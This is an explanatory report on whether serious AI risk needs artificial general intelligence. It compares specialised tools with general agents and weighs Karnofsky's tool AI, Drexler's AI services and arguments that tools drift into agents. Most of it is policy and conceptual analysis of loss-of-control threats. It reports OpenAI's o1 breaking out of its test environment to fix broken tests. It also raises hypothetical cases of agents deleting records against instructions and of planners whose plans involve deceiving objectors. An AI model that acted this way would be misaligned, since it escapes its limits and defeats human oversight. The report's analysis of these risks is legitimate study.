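# Does Dangerous AI Require Artificial General Intelligence?

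## What is meant by general, specialised, tool and agent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a single AI system able to do the cognitive tasks that people can routinely do. Much of the writing on AI catastrophe assumes such a system. Many AI systems in use are narrower. Developers train or tune a specialised model for a single field or task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do a wide range of tasks but need not be AGI.

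Two possible AI catastrophes are an epidemic that someone starts with help from a biology model and a system that keeps acting after its operators have tried to switch it off. If nobody ever builds an AGI, that might rule out one but not the other. This is hard to settle partly because people use "general", "tool" and "agent" in several senses. Two people can agree on all the facts about every existing machine and still disagree about whether any of them is an AGI.

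### Competing definitions of AGI

That disagreement became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) takes this exchange as proof that AGI is now a marketing term. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition or a test, as *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out, and no generally accepted test exists.

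OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires autonomy as well as economic performance, so a system that knew everything but only answered questions would not meet it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the wording does not specify which tasks count or what "most" means. The company now puts less emphasis on AGI. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 address present concerns as well as a future AGI.

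*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a psychological standard, defining AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It splits cognition into ten abilities, following a theory that psychologists developed from a century of ability tests, and gives each ability a tenth of the score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5's results were very uneven, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Stronger models have come out since, so the totals are dated. More importantly for this report, the score deliberately excludes economic value, and although the tests include planning, they do not measure how far a system acts without supervision.

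By a looser standard, AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that language models qualified because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts their view with that of Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term. Bach thinks today's models do not qualify, because a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than they need.

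It would be natural to read these as rough estimates of the same thing, some more generous than others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rejects that reading, and the comparison above bears it out: one standard is about labour, another about a profile of mental abilities, another about breadth alone. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort the definitions along two lines. Some require that a system can already do a task, others only that it can learn to. And the tasks in question may be anything whatever, anything important, anything people can do, or the important part of what people can do. That makes eight possible meanings before anyone has looked at a machine. (Their own conclusion is that the field should drop AGI as a goal.)

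The choice of definition matters for safety. Under the charter's definition, a system could know more than any expert in every subject and still not count as AGI, so long as it did not work autonomously. Under Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, AGI has existed for some years, so the question of whether dangerous AI requires it no longer applies. The plain sense of AGI, a single system able to do the cognitive tasks that people can routinely do, avoids both results. It does not depend on wages or markets, and it requires a system to match what people can do as well as cover a broad range of tasks.

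The word "single" also matters. Shortly after the Astra release, OpenAI presented a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, an unreleased and more capable model generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. AGI Society, which noted in September 2026 that the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny, uses the case to argue that abilities several systems show together are not necessarily abilities of any one of them. That is clearly right for judging Brockman's claim about Astra. Whether the distinction still matters once the systems work together is a separate question, and a more important one for safety.

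### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Three separate properties are more informative than a yes-or-no question about AGI. Autonomy is how far a system acts without direction from people, generality is the breadth of what it can do, and intelligence here means competence within a field, however narrow the field. The initials match those of AGI, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre treats full AGI as the overlap of high levels of all three. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's 2025 essay against building such systems, starts from a diagram of that overlap.

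These properties don't always occur together. A pocket calculator, Musser's example, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Four more familiar systems combine the properties in other ways.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence in its field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Chooses its own moves, but only on the board | Very low | Far above the best players |
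| Protein-structure model, such as AlphaFold | Very low: returns a prediction and stops | Very low | Very high |
| Chatbot without other software attached | Low: replies when someone writes to it | High | Uneven, expert in some subjects |
| Coding agent | Considerable: writes, runs and corrects code over many steps | High in the underlying model, though the product has one main use | High in programming |

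The coding agent in the last row looks specialised because its makers sell it for one kind of work, but it usually runs on a general-purpose language model that could also draft a contract or explain a disease. A product's label is therefore a poor guide to how general the product is, though a better one to what the makers have connected the model to.

An agent here is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Computer scientists have used the word more loosely. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. A stricter definition from 2023, which fits current usage better, requires the system's actions to consistently serve its goals over an extended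 period, without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe autonomy on a six-level scale adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars. At the lowest level, a system can act only as its principal (the person or group it works for) dictates. At the second, it performs one automated task while the principal directly oversees the rest. Halfway up, it handles most tasks alone but needs a person's input for critical decisions. A coding agent is roughly at this level if it works unattended but asks before installing its changes on a live service. At the top level, a system does everything without oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not consider this level desirable unless the system is well contained, robustly aligned with what people want and significantly limited in capability, because full autonomy means that the principal has given up control.

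They also add two properties that the three-part scheme leaves out, goal complexity and efficacy. An agent with simple goals pursues one aim fairly directly, while a more complex one breaks an aim into many subgoals and balances them against one another. The most complex systems generate their own goals and interpret vague instructions. Efficacy is how much a system can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter. A chess engine may control everything on the board, but people can reset the board. An agent with the same control over a power station would have greater efficacy, even if its autonomy, generality and intelligence were no higher.

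### Two meanings of "tool"

"Tool" causes more confusion than any of these terms, because it appears in two phrases that point in nearly opposite directions.

Tool AI is a system that answers or calculates on request and leaves every action to people. With the protein-structure model, for example, a chemist enters a sequence, reads the predicted shape and decides what to do about it. Tool use, by contrast, is when a model calls other software, such as a search engine, a program that runs code, or another model. The model usually does this by producing text in an agreed format that names a program and the inputs for it. Ordinary software around the model reads that text, runs the program and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues, often with another call, and the loop can run for many rounds before a person sees anything.

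A model that uses tools may no longer be tool AI, depending on what the tools let it do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute transactions worth millions of dollars. Both advisers could use the same model, with only the second connected to a trading system, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that the profile of one underlying model may vary hugely with its tools and environment. Tools that send messages, move money or run code on someone else's computer let the model act. A search engine mainly gives it information, and a chatbot that looks things up before it answers still leaves the decision to the reader.

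Surrounding software can also change how capable a model appears, so a claim about what a model can do is incomplete without a description of that software. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system explores unfamiliar environments and works out the goal without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. These figures are from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, as reported in AGI Society's comparison.

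Aguirre uses "Tool AI" more broadly, for any AI that people can reliably control. In *Engineering the future*, the term includes narrow systems that act on their own, such as a bot that bids in auctions. It also includes more powerful autonomous systems if their builders can guarantee limits on what the systems do. For Aguirre, a guarantee must give a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. Someone who defends tool AI in this sense wants AI to be controllable, and need not object to every system that acts on its own. The narrower sense, in which people take every action, is easier to check and is the one used below.

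Tool AI in the narrower sense still affects the world, but through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call this a mediated environment, and they rate efficacy from 0 to 5 by combining the kind of environment with the degree of influence a system has in it. A system with comprehensive influence through human intermediaries gets a 4, as does one with intermediate direct influence over physical things. The numbers are rules of thumb, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say the weightings may need adjusting. But the ordering is sensible, because advice that a whole ministry or industry follows can matter more than a robot that moves boxes.

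### Four designs

These distinctions yield four ways of building a capable system. One task, the search for a new antiviral drug, shows how they differ.

In the simplest case, people run a specialised model. For example, chemists give a structure predictor the protein they want to block, study the output, and choose which compounds to make. The model does one task well, and the chemists plan the work and carry out the other steps.

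A general-purpose model that calls tools takes over much of that planning. It reads the literature, sends a protein to the structure predictor, runs a program that estimates which molecules will bind, and perhaps places an order with a laboratory. Its knowledge of chemistry may be mediocre, but it must be able to choose the right software and interpret the results.

Developers can also divide the work among specialised models, with one for protein structures, one for toxicity, one for planning the synthesis and one for scheduling laboratory robots. An orchestrator, which may be a fixed program or a model, splits the task, hands out the parts and combines the results. If the orchestrator is a general-purpose language model, this design overlaps with the previous one, and many composed systems (several models and tools connected to work on one task) will not fit clearly into either category.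 If it is a fixed program, no single part needs to be general. Aguirre proposes similar composite systems, in which every component falls well short of AGI but the whole is highly general and highly capable.

The remaining design is a single AGI. It could carry out the entire search itself, then do the laboratory's accounts or negotiate its lease without anyone building a new system. An AGI would probably also call tools, but it differs from the other designs because its general ability belongs to the one system and does not depend on a particular arrangement of parts.

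None of these designs has a fixed level of autonomy. A general-purpose model may need a person's approval for every call it makes, or for none. An AGI could in principle be limited to answering questions, but if a system can do a person's work unaided, its owners will be tempted to let it work unsupervised.

### Four kinds of harm

The harms need sorting as well, since "AI catastrophe" covers events with little in common. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and place loss of control among the malfunctions. For the question of whether danger requires AGI, loss of control is better kept apart, because the case that it does rests mainly there. That gives four kinds:

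- Misuse is harm that a person brings about on purpose with an AI system, such as a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon.
- Malfunction is harm from a system that fails at what its users wanted, for instance by giving false medical advice or writing faulty code.
- Harm that accumulates across society comes from many uses together, such as lost jobs or a gradual weakening of people's capacity to decide for themselves, and may involve no single failure.
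- Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's wishes in a way that people can no longer stop or correct.

Those last few words distinguish loss of control from malfunction. An agent that deletes a company's records against instructions has malfunctioned, perhaps disastrously for the company, but if the staff can still shut it down and restore a backup, they have not lost control of it.

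## The argument that specialised AI makes AGI safety concerns moot

If developers never build a general system that pursues goals of its own, loss of control might seem never to arise. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The gravest dangers from AI require a single general system with open-ended goals, meaning goals that no finite amount of work completes.
2. Specialised tools can give buyers what they want from AI.
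3. Developers will therefore build specialised tools instead of general agents.
4. Specialised tools lack the dangerous properties of a general agent, whether people run them singly or connect them.

If all four premises hold, research on controlling AGI prepares for a machine that nobody will build, and the concerns behind it are moot. A weaker conclusion is that the concerns are less severe, because dangerous general agents will be rarer or will arrive later, when defences are better. A single developer building a dangerous agent would refute the strong conclusion, but not necessarily the weaker one. Neither conclusion covers misuse, so anyone who ranks a deliberately started epidemic among the gravest dangers will reject the argument's first premise.

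None of the writers this argument draws on concludes that specialised AI makes AGI safety concerns moot. They also disagree about what the safer alternative to a general agent would be.

### Advice without action

In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell decided not to recommend the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that hoped to design a "Friendly" AGI, one whose built-in goals would be good for humanity. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-director, explained why in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He thought switching on such a machine would be reckless, however carefully its designers had worked. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked the argument that its goals were safe.

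Karnofsky modelled his alternative on Google Maps. The program scores possible routes for distance and likely traffic and shows the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. He split the work of a tool or an agent into two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given their data. The tool then describes that action and its likely effects to the user, whereas the agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the two steps in the code, they can write instructions for reporting the action and leave out those for executing it. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception from such a program, because nothing in it amounts to an instruction to bring about a result in the world.

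Karnofsky called this "tool-AGI", which could be as broad and as intelligent as any other AGI but lacked the power to act. He also expected it to help so much in working out how to make an agent safe that it would render earlier "Friendliness theory" moot. He was therefore calling one organisation's research programme moot, and he still considered agents dangerous.

Karnofsky raised a separate objection about specialised systems in the same essay. Computers already outperformed people in a growing number of fields. He thought such tools might transform the world, or people's ability to prepare for AGI, before AGI appeared, which would make theory written beforehand useless. He likened some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet. This is a version of the weak conclusion, in which AGI may still come but people would be better equipped to deal with it.

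Some people Karnofsky had talked to thought that a tool would turn into an agent anyway. His answers appear in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a reader's repost of the part about tools. He argued that a tool could improve itself for a fixed number of rounds and then stop, leaving a better tool. If it lacked data, it could report which further data would help and let people collect it. People could drop particular steps of human review, he wrote, once experience had shown that the process worked as intended.

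That last allowance covers more than it appears to. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's essay described the same progression as ordinary practice at work. The administrator writes a script to answer a question and, once its answers are reliable, lets it act with as little human input as possible.

Karnofsky had written that practically all software can run as a tool and usually does. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), answering for the Singularity Institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, replied that most software acts without first showing anyone a suggestion. A computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix, and a trading program places orders within microseconds. People overestimate how much software gives advice because that is the kind they see. Yudkowsky was plainly right on this point, and it weakens the idea that software naturally becomes a tool.

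Yudkowsky's main objection was that, for hard problems, a planning tool cannot score every possible action, so it must somehow select which ones to consider, and its advice will depend on that hidden selection. The user may also be unable to check the advice. If the program recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, no human can confirm by inspection that the protein will fold as predicted. Designers might respond by rewarding the program for predictions that users understand and that turn out true. Yudkowsky borrowed a reader's example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true.

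*Tools want to become agents* argues that if a company asks a tool AI for the best plan the company could carry out with its own resources, that plan may well be to put the AI to work on the goal directly. The AI is one of those resources, and it may be better at the work than anything else the company has.

These objections show that a system that only gives advice can still search for harmful plans, but not that it is as dangerous as an agent, since a person has to carry out the plan and can refuse. Yudkowsky conceded that he had not been able to state precisely how much safety human approval adds. The weak conclusion therefore remains plausible, the strong one less so, and both become less plausible as the advice becomes harder to check.

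### General ability without a general agent

Karnofsky proposed a general AI that does not act. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed dividing general capabilities among many systems, some of which could act. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) calls this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. Each service performs a task for a client, and typical services "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

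Drexler's standard example is translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but its job would still be to turn one text into another and then stop. Spending time on acquiring money or avoiding shutdown would only slow it down. Those two aims are examples of convergent instrumental goals, which would help with almost any long-term objective. Drexler argues that they help only with long-term objectives, so a system whose job ends in ten seconds would have little use for them, however intelligent it is.

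A fixed list of services would not amount to general intelligence, because some new task would always fall outside it. Drexler's answer was to include the service of developing new services. The collection could then handle a new task by training a model for it or by combining existing services. Together, the services could do anything an AGI could do, without any single system needing to be able to do it all.

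Drexler applied the same reasoning to the "intelligence explosion", a runaway loop in which AI builds better AI. He assumed that advances in AI will let people automate human tasks bit by bit. Those tasks include AI research, so each improvement will speed up the search for the next. Designing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network architectures and laying out chips are loosely connected jobs, and none of them requires an AI that can do everything. A laboratory automated this way could produce the single self-rewriting machine that earlier writers had mostly pictured, but it would not naturally use one in its own research.

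This account has no self-improving agent, but AI still improves rapidly. Those who cite CAIS as a reason for calm leave out Drexler's conclusion that failures, abuse and economic disruption were likely to arrive sooner than people expected, perhaps in more acute forms. Evaluators have since begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research.

The report does offer reasons to expect services to be safer than a single self-modifying agent. Developers can test a component before they connect it, limit its information and computing power, and restart it from a saved state so that it remembers nothing. They can also have independent systems check one another's proposals for faults. A released system need not keep learning. Drexler compared such a system to a human expert who can no longer form new memories but remains an expert. Developers could collect experience from thousands of copies, train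 a new version centrally and test it before release.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised Drexler's report and added his own opinions in a piece also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. Shah objects that the comparison leaves out the case people worry about, a system that learns or plans while it runs. A trained model with access to an external memory could do that without changing the model itself. Coding agents that keep notes in files between steps already come close to doing this.

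Wei Dai, another reader, raised a different objection in the discussion under Shah's summary. Long-term planning can itself be a service. A planner asked for a way to cure cancer finishes its work when it delivers the plan, but the plan could still include human extinction and the deception of anyone who might object. Shah answered that the dangerous subgoals would then belong to the plan and not to the planner. He thought this would be easier to deal with, since people could inspect the plan or ask for one that interprets the request sensibly, but he admitted that he couldn't really say why. Dai was imagining a user in a hurry who had machines carry out the plans without anyone reading them first. The system as a whole would then be unbounded, even though each service in it was bounded. This seems the most serious gap in the case for CAIS, and Shah agreed that the arguments were not strong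 enough to oblige everyone to accept Drexler's position.

Drexler acknowledged that AI services could be dangerous, and one section of his report is titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks". Services could help bad actors, and they could make products that harm people who enjoy using them. Interactions among service providers might produce agent-like behaviour that nobody designed, a question he left for further study. Services could also help someone build a dangerous AGI, which Drexler thought people would probably do "unless actively prevented". He saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He hoped that strong services would come first and that people would use them to prepare defences.

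Dai doubted that there would be time to prepare for AGI, because someone could assemble one from the available services, or use them to design one, as soon as they were good enough. Drexler's reply, as Shah reconstructed it, is that an AGI would add little to what the services could already do, so there would be little reason to rush to build one. Dai found this hard to reconcile with the report's long discussion of defence against AGI. The dispute depends on whether, as Drexler assumed, an AGI requires conceptual breakthroughs that services do not.

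### Whether specialists outperform generalists

Drexler's forecast rested partly on the belief that separate abilities belong in separate systems. *Book Review* (2019), on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, explained this part of Drexler's report by comparing engineers with evolution. Evolution had to combine writing, invention and strategy in one kind of intelligence, with goals and drives, but engineers do not have to. Google Translate and the Go program AlphaGo were separate AIs, and there was no reason to write one program that did both jobs.

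That was an accurate description of AI in 2019. Language models then took the field in a direction that most people, including Drexler, had not expected. One model now translates, writes programs and answers medical questions, without a separate system for each task. Looking back at his report after the release of GPT-4, Drexler acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. He judged that the new models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a single general system would be needlessly complex. He thought general agents might be easier to build than he had assumed, and he expected people to develop them even though services had reduced their value.

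He stood by another part of the forecast, that developers still adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions, which general ability makes easier. He also stressed that he took the importance of concerns about agents for granted and had meant to add to them, and that he expected the main threat to come from people who used AI irresponsibly or maliciously. So he explicitly rejects the conclusion that AGI concerns are moot, even though he proposed the best-developed alternative to AGI.

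Shah had anticipated the technical problem. In computer vision and language processing, a single network trained on the whole task had repeatedly beaten systems that engineers had assembled from parts. He agreed with Drexler that services would come first, because structured systems need less computing power. But he expected a single AGI agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it.

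Goldfeder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, have since defended the opposite view, arguing that AI should and will specialise. They argue that limited resources favour specialists. Animals that do tolerably well in many environments seldom do best in any, and firms that perform below the market's threshold disappear. Similarly, a model that must spread its capacity over unrelated tasks has less for each. Training on several tasks at once can also make a model worse at some of them, because learning one task can change its parameters in ways that harm another, an effect known as negative transfer. Their main example is AlphaFold, which greatly improved the prediction of protein structures with methods designed for that problem. They doubt that a single system for predicting protein structures and folding laundry would match a specialist at either.

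Proponents base this argument on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns methods that search for good solutions by trying one candidate after another. Averaged over every possible problem, all such methods perform equally well, provided that they never try the same candidate twice.

A small example shows why. Take four boxes in a row, each either empty or holding a coin, which gives 16 possible arrangements. One searcher always opens the two boxes on the left. Another opens the second box, then opens the box to its left if it held a coin and the box to its right if it was empty. Averaged over all 16 arrangements, both searchers find one coin, as does anyone else who opens two different boxes, because the content of one box carries no information about the others. Now suppose there are always two coins, side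 by side, which leaves three arrangements. The first searcher still averages one coin, but the other, who uses what the second box held to choose the next one, averages one and a third.

The adaptive method wins in the second case because it fits the pattern in the arrangements. This supports Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that an algorithm wins by being a good fit for its target, but the theorem doesn't require the target to be narrow. Most possible problems have no pattern, like a list of random numbers, and nobody wants them solved. The problems people care about have a lot in common, since many involve language, arithmetic, cause and effect, or the behaviour of physical objects. A model that learns these shared patterns from broad training can do better at a given task than one trained only on that task, especially when examples are scarce. A general-purpose model may therefore be a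 specialist in the kinds of problem that occur in the human world.

When LeCun's side of the argument appeared online, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the related objection that it confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would have to succeed in every computable environment. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that human beings, with finite time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true, but AGI as defined here has to cover only that fraction.

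Their verdicts on rival definitions support this. They reject definitions that require strong performance across anything computable, calling them infeasible. They call a definition that requires only the range of a well-educated adult inconsistent, because they think human ability should not be called "general". This second objection is about the name and gives no reason to think that nobody can build a system with those abilities.

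The argument from limited resources is stronger, because it doesn't depend on averaging over meaningless problems. Its force depends on how much tasks have in common. A fixed training budget split evenly among a thousand unrelated tasks gives each a thousandth, but when tasks overlap, work on one also counts towards the others. Goldfeder and colleagues concede that joint training can improve performance when tasks share an underlying structure, so experiments have to show whether it helps or harms on balance. They also point out that some large models send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, and they count this as a victory for specialisation. That may be true of the engineering, but the buyer still gets a single system that does many things, which is what matters for safety.

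They have another reason to doubt language models in particular. A language model produces its output piece by piece, and LeCun reasons that if each piece has a chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that *n* pieces are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, that chance is about 37% for a hundred pieces, and it keeps falling as the output gets longer. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the system never recovers from one. A coding agent that runs its program, reads the error message and tries again violates the second assumption, which is a large part of why coding agents can finish long tasks.

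Even if specialisation won out entirely over AGI, that would not make AI safe, and Goldfeder and colleagues do not claim that it would. In place of AGI, they want "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and at useful tasks people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns something new. A system that specialises in protein folding this week and could specialise in breaking into computer networks the next is not narrow in the sense the safety argument requires. Goldfeder and colleagues also recommend combining specialists into larger systems when one is not enough, which again raises the question of what connected tools can do together.

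### Why tools tend to give way to agents

The argument also assumes that developers will be content with systems that leave the acting to people. Gwern Branwen disputes this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents will make more money and be more intelligent.

The economic part of the argument concerns the person who checks the machine's output. If that check takes half the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. This is an instance of Amdahl's law. If a step that takes a share *h* of the original time is left unchanged, speeding up the other steps can't raise the overall speed by more than a factor of 1/*h*. Branwen's example is high-frequency trading, where such a limit would be crippling. In slower work the check may add little time at first, but its share grows as the AI gets faster. An hour's review is 1% of the total when the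 job itself takes 99 hours, and half when an AI does the job in one hour. The pressure to drop the reviewer therefore grows as the AI improves.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", a human and a computer play as a team. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By Branwen's account, from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings in advance. Buyers also want results more than advice, just as someone who asks for directions would usually prefer to be there already. Branwen allows that regulation, or fear of rare disasters, may slow the shift from AI that advises to AI that acts.

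The claim about intelligence is less obvious. A system that chooses what to learn from can learn faster than one that takes whatever data people supply. Suppose engineers want to find a beam's breaking load to within a thousandth of the possible range. They need about a thousand tests if they choose loads at random, but only ten if they always test the midpoint of the remaining range. AlphaGo illustrates the same advantage on a larger scale. Training on records of human games made it roughly as good as a professional, and playing against itself, where it could try positions that no human game contained, made it superhuman. Branwen also argues that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough data to learn when action is unhelpful, it should never do worse than a tool.

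But Branwen uses "action" very broadly, to include a network's choice of which part of an image to examine, how long it computes before it answers, and which examples it trains on next. None of these takes a decision away from people, and a protein-structure model can use all of them and remain tool AI in the sense used here. AlphaGo's practice games took place entirely on simulated boards. There is therefore good evidence that adaptive learning beats passive learning, but weaker evidence that a system must act in the outside world to become highly intelligent. The evidence for this second claim is strongest for subjects that nobody can simulate well, where the only way to learn more is to run real experiments.

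Much of this is compatible with Drexler's position. He counted stable, task-focused agents among the services, and he accepted that the need for speed would lead people to hand over tactical decisions in markets and on battlefields. He thought strategic decisions were different because the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people have time to weigh the advice, so they have little to gain by giving up control. This distinction is reasonable while events move slowly enough for people to deliberate, but it is weaker if a rival's tactical systems can change the strategic situation overnight.

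The two objections to the premise about developers should be assessed separately, because one can succeed while the other fails. Branwen gives strong reasons to expect agents, but a trading agent can be fully autonomous and have no abilities outside markets. Shah's point about training a single network on the whole task gives reasons to expect generality, though a general model can be confined to answering questions. The classic danger requires a single system that is both general and an agent, with a goal that extends beyond the task. Language models are already general, and ordinary software can give them tools to act with, so it is now easy to turn a general model into an agent.

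A newer version of the objection does not depend on what developers choose. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven and agent-like, whatever their engineers want. One of its examples is OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The model showed initiative on an assigned task, which is far short of having a lasting goal of its own. Still, the episode is evidence against the idea that a product remains a tool because its maker calls it one.

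### Facts and mechanisms

Two of the four premises are factual claims. Readers can check them by comparing specialised systems with general ones on the work that customers pay for, and by looking at what companies sell and plan to sell, including Microsoft's proposal for a "humanist superintelligence". The answers may change with the next generation of models. The weak conclusion requires the claim about developers to hold only as a general tendency, but the strong conclusion requires it to hold without exception, in every country and for as long as anyone can build a general agent. Even if the market mostly bought specialised tools, scientific ambition or military rivalry could lead a single laboratory to build one.

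The other two premises are about how AI systems could cause harm, which product catalogues cannot show. One is that the gravest dangers require a general system with open-ended goals. Testing it means following each kind of harm step by step and asking which abilities each step requires. The other is that specialised tools stay harmless when connected. Testing it means finding out what the tools can do together, including whether they can form a patchwork AGI, a group with general ability that no member has alone.

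## What AI developers are building

Developers' statements, training runs and products all provide evidence on whether AI is moving towards specialised tools, but they don't always support the same conclusion. Statements of purpose are the weakest evidence, because they are easy to make and companies use them to attract staff and investors. A large training run is stronger evidence, because the developer commits a great deal of money to one kind of model. Sales show what customers will pay for, but a product named for one task can contain a very general model.

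### Stated aims

The biggest American developers are still trying to build general systems, although some avoid the term AGI. OpenAI features the term less prominently in its principles than it once did, yet in September 2026 its president welcomed reporters to the AGI era. A month later *'It's Soon'*, an article in The Free Press Journal, reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is close to the sense used here.

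Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence", but the "powerful AI" he described in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is effectively a general agent. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work alone on a task for days or weeks. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes laws to slow progress toward such systems, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He does not propose building narrower systems instead.

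At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) promised everyone an assistant that would help them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with a central superintelligence that automates all valuable work. The two differ in who directs the system, but an assistant that helps with whatever its owner wants still has to be general.

Yann LeCun, who wants the field to drop AGI as a goal, left Meta and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). It works on "world models", networks that learn to predict how a situation will change, including the results of an action. When LeCun announced the company in November 2025, he said he wanted systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan complex sequences of actions. He doubts that language models can lead to such systems, so his method differs from that of developers who rely on them. The systems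 would differ less in what they do, because a machine that plans its own actions in the physical world is an agent working in a broad field.

### Microsoft's case

Microsoft is the only large developer that has made specialisation part of its case for safety. Its earlier focus on limited systems was partly contractual. According to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, Microsoft's previous agreement with OpenAI prevented it from pursuing AGI, and in the meantime it developed smaller language models and software for images and voice. The two companies then renegotiated, and in November 2025 Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a superintelligence team of its own.

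In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) argued that a superintelligence that kept improving itself would have to be contained and aligned again and again, forever, and that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part. He wrote that he had met nobody with a reassuring account of how to do this. He therefore proposed systems that have limited autonomy and "tend towards the domain specific". He wrote that this approach "poses less severe alignment or containment challenges" because each superintelligence would be more focused.

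Suleyman's position is a version of the weak conclusion, that specialisation makes the dangers less severe. It combines two safeguards, a narrow field and restricted autonomy, either of which could be used without the other, and he does not estimate how much each contributes. In one place he describes the approach as delivering the benefits without the uncontrollable risks, but near the end he hopes only that it "can avoid some of the risks", which is easier to defend. He also acknowledges a collective action problem, in which less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely.

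The plan was partly general from the start. Two of the three applications in Suleyman's essay, medicine and clean energy, are recognisable fields, though energy as he describes it ranges from batteries and fusion to supply chains. The third is an AI companion for everyone that would help people learn, act, be productive and feel supported, which is more than any one field of work covers. In his interview with Axios about the launch, Suleyman said that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, and that Microsoft was pursuing it too. He added that progress could not be "subject to no constraints". In his essay, he had given continuous self-improvement as the reason containment would be a never-ending task.

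The first large batch of models followed in June 2026. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the transcript of the launch speech, lists seven. Six were specialised: two for images, two for speech, one for transcription and one for code. The seventh, MAI-Thinking-1, was a general reasoning model, although Microsoft promoted it mainly for reasoning and software engineering. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that professional raters preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a blind comparison over 1,276 varied tasks. MAI-Thinking-1 can also call other software, and its training included reading code, editing files, running tests and recovering from its own mistakes.

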